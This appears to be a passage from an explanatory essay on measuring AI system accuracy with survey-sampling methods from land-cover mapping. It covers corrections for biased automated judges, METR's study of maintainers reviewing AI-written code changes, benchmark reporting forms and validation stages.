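Suppose the evaluator had drawn a simple random sample of 1,000 reports, and by chance 5.0% of them were flagged, but only 4.0% of all reports were. If engineers found a serious risk in 5.5% of the sample, that figure is probably too high, because the sample contains too many flagged reports. The factor λ determines how far to lower it. For this system the best value is 0.68, which is the share of flagged reports that show a serious risk (70%) minus the share of cleared reports that do (2%). The corrected estimate is 5.5% + 0.68 × (4.0% −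 5.0%), or about 4.8%.

Without tuning, λ is 1, and a poor system can make the estimate noisier than one from the experts' labels alone. For a rare class, this happens roughly when the system's precision falls below 50%. With tuning, λ shrinks towards zero as the system's verdicts become less informative, and the estimate approaches the one from the experts' labels alone. Survey statisticians have long called the untuned version a difference estimator and the tuned one a regression estimator. Tyukavina and colleagues note that the untuned version has the small advantage of being unbiased at any sample size, while estimating λ from a very small sample introduces some bias.

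The gain in precision can be large when the automatic labels are good. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a study by Pickering and colleagues (2021) in which coarser maps of whole regions cut the standard error for Peru's tree-cover loss from 9.1% to 5.1%, and for the wheat area of Pakistan's Punjab province from 9.0% to 3.6%.

### An 86% accurate map that missed two-fifths of the maize

Lu and colleagues used a simulation to separate a map's accuracy from its bias. They treated an official 2022 crop map of Iowa as the truth and drew 100,000 random locations, 35% of which were maize. They then introduced errors by selecting 40% of the locations at random and randomly relabelling each one as maize or not maize. They varied the probability of choosing maize and compared the altered map's maize count with the true count.

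In the most extreme case, 40% of locations were relabelled, all as "not maize". The map was correct at the other 60% of locations and at the 65% of relabelled locations that were not maize, so its accuracy was 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 86%. But every error was a maize location labelled "not maize", so the map showed maize at only 0.6 × 35%, or 21%, of locations, instead of the true 35%.

In another version, 35% of the new labels were maize, which was the correct proportion. With enough relabelling, accuracy dropped to 73%, but the map still showed about 35% maize because the errors cancelled, so it gave a better total than the more accurate map.

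The team also drew 100 locations at random, used their true labels to correct the damaged maps, and averaged the results over 100 such draws. The corrected estimates stayed centred on 35% however biased the map was. The map's accuracy affected only how precise the estimates were. Using the 96% accurate map gave the same precision as collecting nearly six times as many true labels without a map, compared with only 1.2 times as many for the 73% accurate map.

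The researchers chose the errors in this experiment, so it shows what can happen but not how often. In a second test, they used real data to estimate how much of the Brazilian Amazon people had deforested between 2000 and 2015. All the methods gave estimates between 5% and 6%, and even counting the pixels of a NASA map was about right. Lu and colleagues add that nobody could have known this without the 1,386 reference labels. Using those labels to correct the map-based estimates gave the same precision as using 1.8 to 2.4 times as many labels without the map.

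### When the experts make mistakes too

So far the engineers' conclusions have counted as the truth. If they make mistakes at a known rate, the evaluator can correct for that as well. The correction uses two rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here the share of truly serious reports that the engineers call serious. Specificity is the share of safe reports that they call safe. If θ is the true share of serious reports, the engineers will call this share serious:

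observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it bears their names.

Suppose the engineers have a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. If no report showed a serious risk, they would still call 5% of them serious. The evaluator observed only 4.7%, so the formula gives (0.0472 + 0.95 − 1)/0.9, or −0.3%. A share can't be negative, so she would report zero. Based on the total alone, the engineers' mistakes could account for every report they called serious.

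For a rare class, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. The table shows what the observed 4.7% would become.

| Engineers' specificity | True share if sensitivity is 95% | True share if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| 98% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |

Tyukavina and colleagues cite a more extreme calculation by Foody. If a class covers 0.5% of a region and the reference labels are 80% accurate, the class appears to cover 20.3%, more than 40 times its real area.

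The evaluator can rule out the worst case by looking at the flagged and cleared reports separately. If there were no real risks and the engineers had a specificity of 95%, they would have called about 15 of the 300 flagged reports serious, but they called 210 serious. They would also have called about 35 of the 700 cleared reports serious, but they called only 14 serious, and the chance of so few would be less than one in 1,000. Either their specificity is better than 95%, or it is better on cleared reports than on flagged ones.

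But if the engineers' specificity on cleared reports were 98%, their errors would be enough to explain all 14 missed risks. The estimated total would then drop to about 2.8%, and the system's recall might be close to 100% instead of 59%. The recheck of those 14 reports is therefore very important. To measure a specificity of 98% directly to within one point, the evaluator would need about 750 reports that she knew to be safe.

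### Correcting a language model's grades

A language model that grades another system's answers as correct or wrong has the same two error rates. The judge in the earlier example accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, so it gave a score of 60% to a system that was right half the time. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%, so the corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

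In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both rates from a calibration set, a smaller group of answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval for the corrected score and an adaptive way of building the calibration set that narrows the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the correction behaves in large samples, assuming that the calibration answers are independent of the test answers and that the formula's denominator is not zero.

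*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The correction divides by their sum minus 1, so it can greatly magnify errors even when this denominator is well above zero. If both are 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and a 2-point chance error in the judge's score becomes a 10-point error in the corrected score. A judge that inaccurate adds almost no information, and the evaluator would do better to spend her money on human grades.

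*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a large study of scientific peer review, used the correction. An automatic classifier decided which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). The correction would therefore lower an apparent rate of similar pairs from 10% to 8.1%, or from 4% to about 1%. The study reported zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%, because the classifier's false positives alone could produce a rate that low.

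That cut-off depends on three errors among 94 pairs. A cautious 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%, so a similarity rate of 6% might be mostly real or entirely false positives. To account for this, the study recalculated the result in 10,000 simulations, each with newly drawn values for both rates and a new selection of the 82 papers. The simulations cover chance errors in the two rates but still assume each rate is the same for every kind of pair.

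Prediction-powered inference does not need that assumption if experts grade a random sample of the answers the evaluator wants to score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a closely related estimator. It replaces each of the judge's grades with the average human grade for answers that received that grade, then adds the average remaining error. With yes-or-no grades, the replacement is the same step the map makers take when they replace each flag with 0.70 and each clearance with 0.02.

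The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on where the expert labels come from. Suppose a second authority uses the inspection system, but only 1% of its reports show a serious risk. The system flags 1.84% of them. If we count each flag as 0.70 and each clearance as 0.02, as at the first authority, we estimate the share at 3.3%, more than three times the true figure, because precision changes with prevalence. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the system's recall and specificity gives the correct 1%, as long as those rates are the same at both authorities.

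A judge's two rates can also differ between the AI systems it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says an evaluator can reuse the rates for a new system only if the judge treats every system's answers alike. Suppose the judge in the earlier example accepts 50% of a new system's wrong answers instead of 30%. If the new system's true accuracy is 50%, the judge will score it at 70%, and correcting that score with the old rates will lower it only to 67%.

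### What maintainers thought of 296 AI-written code changes

Automatic and expert grades can differ most in what they measure. SWE-bench Verified, for example, grades software fixes only by running tests. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, also care whether a fix is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026) asked maintainers to judge changes that were also graded with the tests.

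METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For each change, they said whether they would merge it (accept it into the project) or request revisions, and gave their main reason. They worked on GitHub, where such reviews normally happen. METR did not penalize the models for not adding tests, because nobody had prompted them to.

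The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR told them that some of the changes they were reviewing were written by humans, but not which ones. It acknowledges that they might have recognised a change from their own project's history or guessed from its style that a machine had written it.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes. On average, they rated those changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned final details on which reviewers differ. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

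| Average gap between test results and merge decisions | Percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 34.9 | 2.2 |
| After adjustment | 24.2 | 2.7 |
| After adjustment, scikit-learn only | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| After adjustment, Sphinx only | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| After adjustment, pytest only | 43.1 | 5.2 |

Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. The unadjusted figures imply that they accepted about two in five.

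METR's adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the real gap is wider than 24 points. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 changes, and METR's standard errors don't include that uncertainty. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points.

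Maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the fault at all. The test pass rate rose sharply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the failures were only about code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this area than the Anthropic models.

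To check whether the maintainers were simply too strict, METR also tried counting a change as a success if its reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

### The changes that failed the tests

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such changes covering 27 tasks, and found one task (3.7%) on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. With so few tasks, a 95% interval extends to 19%, and METR had not chosen the changes at random.

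OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the problems in its audit had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark should be lower. A faulty test can also reject changes that really are bad.

The existence of a gap is much better established than its exact size, because an error in METR's assumption could shrink the gap but probably not eliminate it. METR's published counts imply that about 57% of the AI changes passed the tests. At that rate, the adjusted gap would disappear only if maintainers had merged nearly 40% of the changes that failed, which is about as often as they merged those that passed. That seems unlikely, since it would mean that test results were almost unrelated to merge decisions. But if they had merged 19% of the failed changes, the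 gap would fall from 24 points to about 12.

METR cautions that the results don't compare AI with people on equal terms, because the models had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and the maintainers could not use the automatic checks they normally rely on. There was weak evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR considered only models that were the best when released.

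The newest model in METR's study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in 2025. An evaluator can't use the study's merge rates to correct a 2026 model's test score, because the mix of good and bad changes that pass the tests may be different for newer models. She would need maintainers to review a new sample of that model's changes.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Another approach is to build the maintainers' standards into the automatic grader. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched a benchmark that does this in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version, in which a grader checks each change against hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, including whether the change follows the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40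 hours on each task.

Some criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a fault in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same fault, a good engineer would fix both. Cognition applied similar scrutiny to the human solutions that projects had merged, and in 80% of the tasks its reference solution differs from the original. Like the 68% in METR's study, this suggests that a past merge is an imperfect guide to what a careful reviewer would accept.

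| Model | Score on FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop from its score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than the ones METR studied, and these tasks are much harder, so the scores don't show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments has narrowed.

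The scores are also not merge rates. A change scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise gets the weighted total of the criteria it meets. A model could reach 45% by avoiding blocking failures on half the tasks and averaging 90% on those, or by avoiding them on three-quarters of the tasks and averaging 60% on those. If a maintainer would merge anything without a blocking failure, the merge rate would be 50% in the first case and 75% in the second.

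Even a published share of changes without blocking failures would reflect only the written criteria, and maintainers may reject a change for a reason nobody wrote down. To estimate the real merge rate, an evaluator could draw a random sample of the graded changes, hide the grades, and ask maintainers which ones they would merge. She could then correct the automatic result using the same method as for the count of flagged reports.

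## Writing and checking the evaluation report

An evaluator has to publish her estimates with enough detail for a stranger to use and check them, and AI evaluators often leave some of that detail out. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Three sources gave the language model QwQ-32B scores of 76%, 70% and 12% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. A reader can't tell which score to believe without knowing how each source ran the test. Their database lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

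### A reporting form

Tyukavina and colleagues give map assessors three checklists of what to publish, one each for sampling, reference labels and analysis. The form below lists those items in the order a reader needs them and adds a few that an AI evaluation requires. The last column shows what Reuel and colleagues' database can record.

| Field | What the evaluator states | Map checklists | *Evaluation Cards* database |
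|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and judgment | Who will act on the output, and the exact judgment they rely on | Not listed | The benchmark's goal, audience and tasks |
| Population and version | The cases and period covered, and the system's version and settings | Population required | Model, settings, source of the data |
| Sampling | How she chose cases, with inclusion probabilities | Required | Origin and size of the data |
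| Reference labels | Who made them, from what evidence, and how often they disagreed | Required, with grades for independence and quality | Annotation method, and who ran the test |
| Weighted error matrix | Each cell as a share of the population | Required | No field |
| Precision and recall | Estimates with intervals | Required, with standard errors | Any metric, with uncertainty optional |
| Subgroups | Results for groups that matter to the decision | Optional | Subsets of the benchmark |
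| Departures from the plan | What changed, and how much it could matter | Required elsewhere in the protocol | In the wider framework, but no field |
| What she did not test | Cases, dangers and uses outside the evaluation | Not listed | Known limitations and unsuitable uses |

The map checklists have no field for a decision, probably because the makers of a global map can't foresee what its many users will plan with it. An evaluator working for one authority usually knows the decision, and can also record in advance how much error the authority can tolerate. Some map users set such limits. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, the Global Climate Observing System accepts a maximum error of 25% or 35% for each land-cover class, depending on the product. If the safety authority had said beforehand that it could tolerate missing a quarter of the serious risks, nobody could argue afterwards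 that missing 41% was good enough.

The matrix has to keep the real proportions of the classes. Some map makers "normalise" theirs, rescaling it until all the rows and columns have equal totals. *Accuracy Assessment in Convolutional Neural Network-Based Deep Learning Remote Sensing Studies* (Maxwell, Warner and Guillén, 2021) advises against this because the result describes an imaginary landscape where every class is equally common. Normalising the inspection system's matrix would raise both its precision and its recall to 91%, although the system finds only 59% of the serious risks.

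Maxwell and colleagues also found that some measures go by several names in studies that use deep learning, the method behind most current image classifiers. An evaluator should therefore define each measure briefly, as in "precision, the share of flags that are right".

### The form for the inspection system

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and judgment | The authority visits flagged sites and files the other reports. A report shows a serious risk if qualified engineers conclude that the conditions it describes could kill or badly injure someone before the next scheduled inspection. |
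| Population and version | All 100,000 reports received last year, typed and handwritten; version 1 of the system, with the authority's usual settings |
| Sampling | Random selection of 300 of the 4,000 flagged reports (inclusion probability 7.5%) and 700 of the 96,000 cleared ones (0.73%) |
| Reference labels | Two engineers judged each report separately without seeing the verdict, then discussed any disagreement. They used the maintenance log and visited doubtful sites. They agreed at first on 950 of the 1,000 reports, and both initially saw a serious risk in 186 of the 224 reports finally labelled serious. Other engineers rechecked the 14 missed risks, mixed with 86 other reports, and changed no labels. |
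| Weighted error matrix | Correct flags 2.80%, false alarms 1.20%, missed risks 1.92%, correct clearances 94.08% |
| Precision and recall | Precision 70% (65% to 75%); recall 59% (47% to 72%); overall accuracy 96.9% (95.9% to 97.9%) |
| Subgroups | Typed reports: precision 73%, recall 67% (53% to 82%). Handwritten reports: precision 50%, recall 28% (8% to 48%) |
| Departures from the plan | Nine sites with cleared reports closed before engineers could visit. The engineers judged these reports safe from the documents, with low confidence. |
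| What she did not test | Dangers that inspectors overlooked; this year's reports; other authorities; later versions of the system |

The subgroup results could change what the authority does, because handwritten reports are about a tenth of the total but contain roughly 690 of the 1,920 missed risks. The authority might have engineers read all the handwritten reports and use the system only for the typed ones. The estimate for handwritten reports is rough because it is based on five missed risks in the sample, but the intervals for the two groups don't overlap.

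The evaluator should choose the subgroups before she sees the results. If she compares 20 pairs of groups that do not really differ, she can expect about one "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% level.

Map users have a similar reason to ask for local results, because a map's accuracy varies from place to place. Tyukavina and colleagues advise caution about using a map for one country when its makers have validated it only globally, and they encourage users to assess the map themselves in the region they care about.

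They also recommend checking a map for conspicuous clusters of errors, which can destroy users' trust while barely changing the accuracy figures. The inspection system, for example, might misread every report from one inspector who uses unusual abbreviations. A sample of 1,000 could easily include none of those reports, but someone browsing the verdicts by inspector would notice the errors. Browsing supplements the random sample but can't replace it.

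The evaluator can calculate the worst case for the nine closed sites. If all nine reports had really shown a serious risk, the sample would contain 23 missed risks instead of 14, and recall would be 47%. Readers can then decide how much the missing visits matter.

### Rewriting the headline

The supplier might summarise the same system as "99% of facts right, 97% accurate". Both figures are true. But a manager who read them would probably assume that the filed reports contained very few serious risks. The evaluator's summary starts with the judgment that the authority acts on:

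> The system finds about 59% of the reports that show a serious risk (95% interval: 47% to 72%). About 70% of its flags are right (65% to 75%). It extracts 99% of dates, sites and readings correctly.

A count may be clearer still. The filed reports contain about 1,900 serious risks, with an interval from about 900 to 2,900.

Recall comes first because a missed risk could kill someone. If wasted visits were the greater worry, the summary should start with precision.

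Any headline that includes a checkable score should also include the judgment score, or a statement that none exists. This rule would prevent the most misleading headlines. A supplier that has tested only extraction can comply by writing, "The system extracts 99% of dates, sites and readings correctly. Nobody has measured how well it recognises serious risks." The second sentence costs nothing to add, so a small company can follow the rule as easily as a large one.

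The map guidelines have no such rule, and the closest equivalent is their requirement to publish each class's accuracy along with overall accuracy. A supplier could also follow the rule and still mislead, for example by quoting the 98% precision from a balanced test set, so the judgment score has to come from a completed form.

Short summaries matter because many readers see nothing else. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because officials have little time to piece together technical details. The team's website therefore opens with a plain-language summary of each benchmark, including what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The missing judgment score would fit well under the main caveat.

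### Publishing results case by case

Readers of a completed form still have to trust the evaluator's arithmetic and labels. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the results for each test item whenever law and ethics allow. A release would contain the item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

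They used the archive to examine part of bAbI, an old benchmark whose questions are meant to test simple deduction. A typical question says which animals each species fears, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. If the questions measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should make no difference. The models' scores apparently depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which nobody could have found from an average score.

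Tyukavina and colleagues similarly ask map makers to publish the reference label for every sampled location, along with the evidence for it. The inspection evaluator can't publish the reports because they contain names and details of dangerous sites, but she can publish a table of 1,000 rows giving each report's inclusion probability, the system's verdict, both engineers' first labels, the final label, the engineers' confidence, and whether the report was handwritten. Anyone could recalculate her results from that table, but an auditor would need confidential access to the reports to check whether the engineers were right.

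### Four stages of validation

The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites sorts maps into four stages by how well they have been validated. The stages describe the quality of the evidence, and a new map does not have to pass through them in order. The right-hand column shows the stages adapted to AI.

| Stage | Land-cover map | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small sample, not necessarily random, that may not cover the whole period; publication not required | Someone tries the system on whatever cases are available |
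| 2 | A probability sample, typically of more than 30 locations, and a peer-reviewed paper, but some flaws or gaps in the description | A random sample of real cases with expert labels, but an incomplete form |
| 3 | A probability sample, good practice throughout, and standard errors for overall and class accuracy | A complete form that outsiders have reviewed |
| 4 | A stage 3 assessment that the makers update with each release | A complete form that the evaluator updates for each version and as the cases change |

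By this standard, most AI benchmark scores would be stage 1 evidence about real use, no matter how many questions the benchmark has. A stage 1 test can still be useful. Tyukavina and colleagues say it gives some idea of where a map's errors are and what causes them.

Peer review is the hardest requirement to adapt, because a developer may replace the model before a journal finishes reviewing the paper. A quicker outside review could serve the same purpose if the reviewers can see the data and publish their objections, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

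Whoever assigns a stage number can get it wrong, so readers should also check the sampling method. Tyukavina and colleagues define stage 3 as requiring a probability sample. Yet they place one map, GLC-FCS30, at that stage while noting that its reference data are a compilation of existing datasets, not such a sample.

### Grades for independence and quality

The map checklists' star grades for independence can be adapted in the same way.

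| Stars | Land-cover map | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| One | The maker tests the map on held-back training data, which must be a probability sample | The developer tests the system on held-back training examples |
| Two | The reference sample is separate and its interpreters don't know the map's labels, but the maker's own team runs the test | The developer collects new cases and hides the verdicts from the experts |
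| Three | As for two stars, but a separate organisation runs the test | An outside organisation chooses the cases, obtains the labels and calculates the results |

For large language models, even a test run by one outsider may not deserve three stars. If the questions come from a public benchmark, the evaluator often can't show that they are separate from the training data. If she grades the answers with a model from the same developer as the tested system, the grader may share that system's errors, as Kim and colleagues found.

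The stars also do not reflect funding. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for her fee, access to the model and permission to publish. She should state who paid and whether the developer could change or suppress her report. Reuel and colleagues' database records whether the developer, a third party or both ran a test, but it relies on what the sources declare.

A second set of stars covers the quality of the reference labels. Three stars require that doubtful labels were checked and that the labels came from better evidence and a better method than the map did. The inspection evaluation would earn three stars on both scales, because an outsider ran it, the engineers resolved their disagreements, and they had the maintenance log and site visits. An evaluator whose engineers reread the same reports once, without a log or a second opinion, might claim two stars for quality by arguing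 that engineers judge more carefully than the system does.

### A new assessment for each new version

An accuracy figure applies only to the version recorded in the form. When the supplier releases version 2, the headline should describe it as unassessed until someone assesses it.

The evaluator can often reuse much of her earlier work. She first runs version 2 on last year's 100,000 reports and counts how many verdicts change. If only 20 do, recall can't have changed by more than about 20 in 4,720, or 0.4 percentage points, and she needs no new labels to know this.

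Suppose instead that version 2 flags 1,500 reports that version 1 cleared. Her sample of 700 cleared reports probably includes only about 11 of them, too few to estimate how many of the new flags are right. She can draw another 150 at random from the 1,500 and have engineers judge them. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a similar method for annual global maps, in which assessors keep the original sample and add locations where the land cover has changed. The formulas must allow for strata that no longer match the map's classes.

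Map assessors also have to update old labels, because a forest may have become a field. They first recheck the places where an algorithm detects a likely change, then a random sample of the rest in case it missed any changes. Tyukavina and colleagues still recommend rechecking every location after a set period, such as five years. Although last year's inspection reports won't change, the authority may change its definition of a serious risk, and engineers would then have to reconsider at least the borderline cases.

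None of this shows how well version 2 will do on this year's reports. To find out, the evaluator needs a new random sample of those reports, especially if inspectors have started using a different form or the authority has taken over new kinds of site. She also needs new cases if the supplier has seen the engineers' labels, since it could have trained version 2 on them.

### Cost

People usually object that all this costs too much. The 30% of a mapping budget that Tyukavina and colleagues recommend is a rule of thumb that excludes the cost of training data. The number of cases an evaluator needs hardly depends on the size of the population, so 30% may be more than a huge project needs and too little for a small one.

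A better comparison is with the time lost to errors. If two engineers each spend an hour on each of the 1,000 reports, the desk work takes 2,000 hours, not counting visits. If an engineer loses an eight-hour day to each of the 1,200 false alarms, the authority wastes 9,600 hours a year. The desk work then takes about a fifth of the time lost to one year's false alarms, and the authority also learns about the risks it is missing.

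Several organisations can share the cost of a labelled collection. Thirty regional experts labelled 21,752 locations for the European Union's Copernicus global land-cover map, and other researchers have since used those labels to compare 10-metre maps. Safety authorities could pool inspection reports in the same way, although each would still have to weight the results to match its own cases. Someone also has to maintain a shared collection. Tyukavina and colleagues say that current funding is insufficient and that the usual three-year research grant is unsuitable for this work.

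Publishing the item-level data takes less work than producing it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that the model has already generated its responses, so the extra work is mostly converting, checking and uploading files.

### Leaks and secrecy

Publishing test items could also make contamination worse. But according to the proposal, developers can filter out items only if they know them, and published responses help outsiders investigate suspected contamination. This argument is stronger for accidental contamination than for deliberate cheating. For other cases, the proposal allows evaluators to hold some items back, give access only to verified researchers, or delay publication for a fixed period.

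The map guidelines contain a similar exception. If a reference set is meant for testing several organisations' maps, assessors may withhold its individual labels so that nobody trains on them. They must state the reason prominently and publish measures of the labels' quality instead, such as how certain the interpreters were or how often they agreed. If privacy or ownership prevents full release, Tyukavina and colleagues ask assessors to share the data without the exact locations.

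The same approach works for commercial and security secrets. A company testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon has good reason to hide the questions and answers. But it can usually report how many questions there were, who wrote them, how often the graders agreed and which errors they made. If even the score is sensitive, an outside reviewer can inspect it in confidence and publish a conclusion.

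An evaluator can more easily change a plan after seeing the results if the plan is secret. One safeguard that Reuel and colleagues list is publishing a cryptographic hash of the secret plan. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the string. If the evaluator publishes the hash before the test, an auditor can later confirm that the plan is the original. The hash can't show whether the plan was good, or whether the developer ran other tests and hid the bad results. Reuel and colleagues therefore also ask about unreported evaluations in their framework.

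### How well map makers follow their own rules

Land-cover mapping itself often falls short of these standards. Tyukavina and colleagues say that most recent global land-cover maps have reached stage 3, though many still lack rigorous validation. They list 12 widely available global maps that cover at least one year after 2013.

| Finding | Maps, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Clearly at stage 3 or 4 | 7 |
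| At stage 2, or between stages 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Reference data fully available to the public | 3 |
| Validation fully updated for new releases | 2 |

For FROM-GLC10, one of the 12, they could find no validation details except the overall accuracy. It was also unclear which reference data its makers had used.

Newer methods have not brought better reporting. Maxwell and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly selected papers from 2020 that applied deep learning to remote sensing. The papers rarely included a complete error matrix, and even fewer included one that estimated proportions in the mapped area. They mostly used the terms and measures of computer vision. However, they stood out for testing models on entirely new data, such as images from other regions or sensors, and many AI evaluators would do well to do the same.

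AI reporting appears to have similar gaps. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Some of that gap may come from the collection, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from the tool that extracts the details. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. For the 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' included 17% of them on average.

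Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks because they want to make gaps visible without enforcing a standard. In mapping, journals and the managers of the public list of validated maps can reject a poor assessment. A buyer can likewise reject a poor assessment of an AI system. The safety authority could require a completed form in its contract and refuse to pay for an upgrade that nobody has assessed.

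### Questions for a reader

A reader without statistical training can learn a lot about an evaluation by looking for answers to these questions:

- What will someone decide with the system's output, and did the evaluator measure that judgment or something easier to check?
- Could every case in the population have entered the sample, and does the population include cases like mine?
- Did the evaluator test the version I would use, with the same settings?
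- Who decided the correct answers, what evidence did they have, and did they know the system's verdicts?
- How many of the important cases does the system miss, and how many missed cases did the evaluator actually find?
- Do the results hold at both ends of the interval, and for the groups I care about?
- Who ran and paid for the test, and what did they leave out?

If a reader can't answer the first two questions from the report, they shouldn't base a decision on its score, however high. If the other answers are incomplete, they have reason to ask the evaluator for more information. Tyukavina and colleagues encourage users to look at some of the individual labels when these are public, and to tell the map's makers or the journal's editors if the labels seem wrong.
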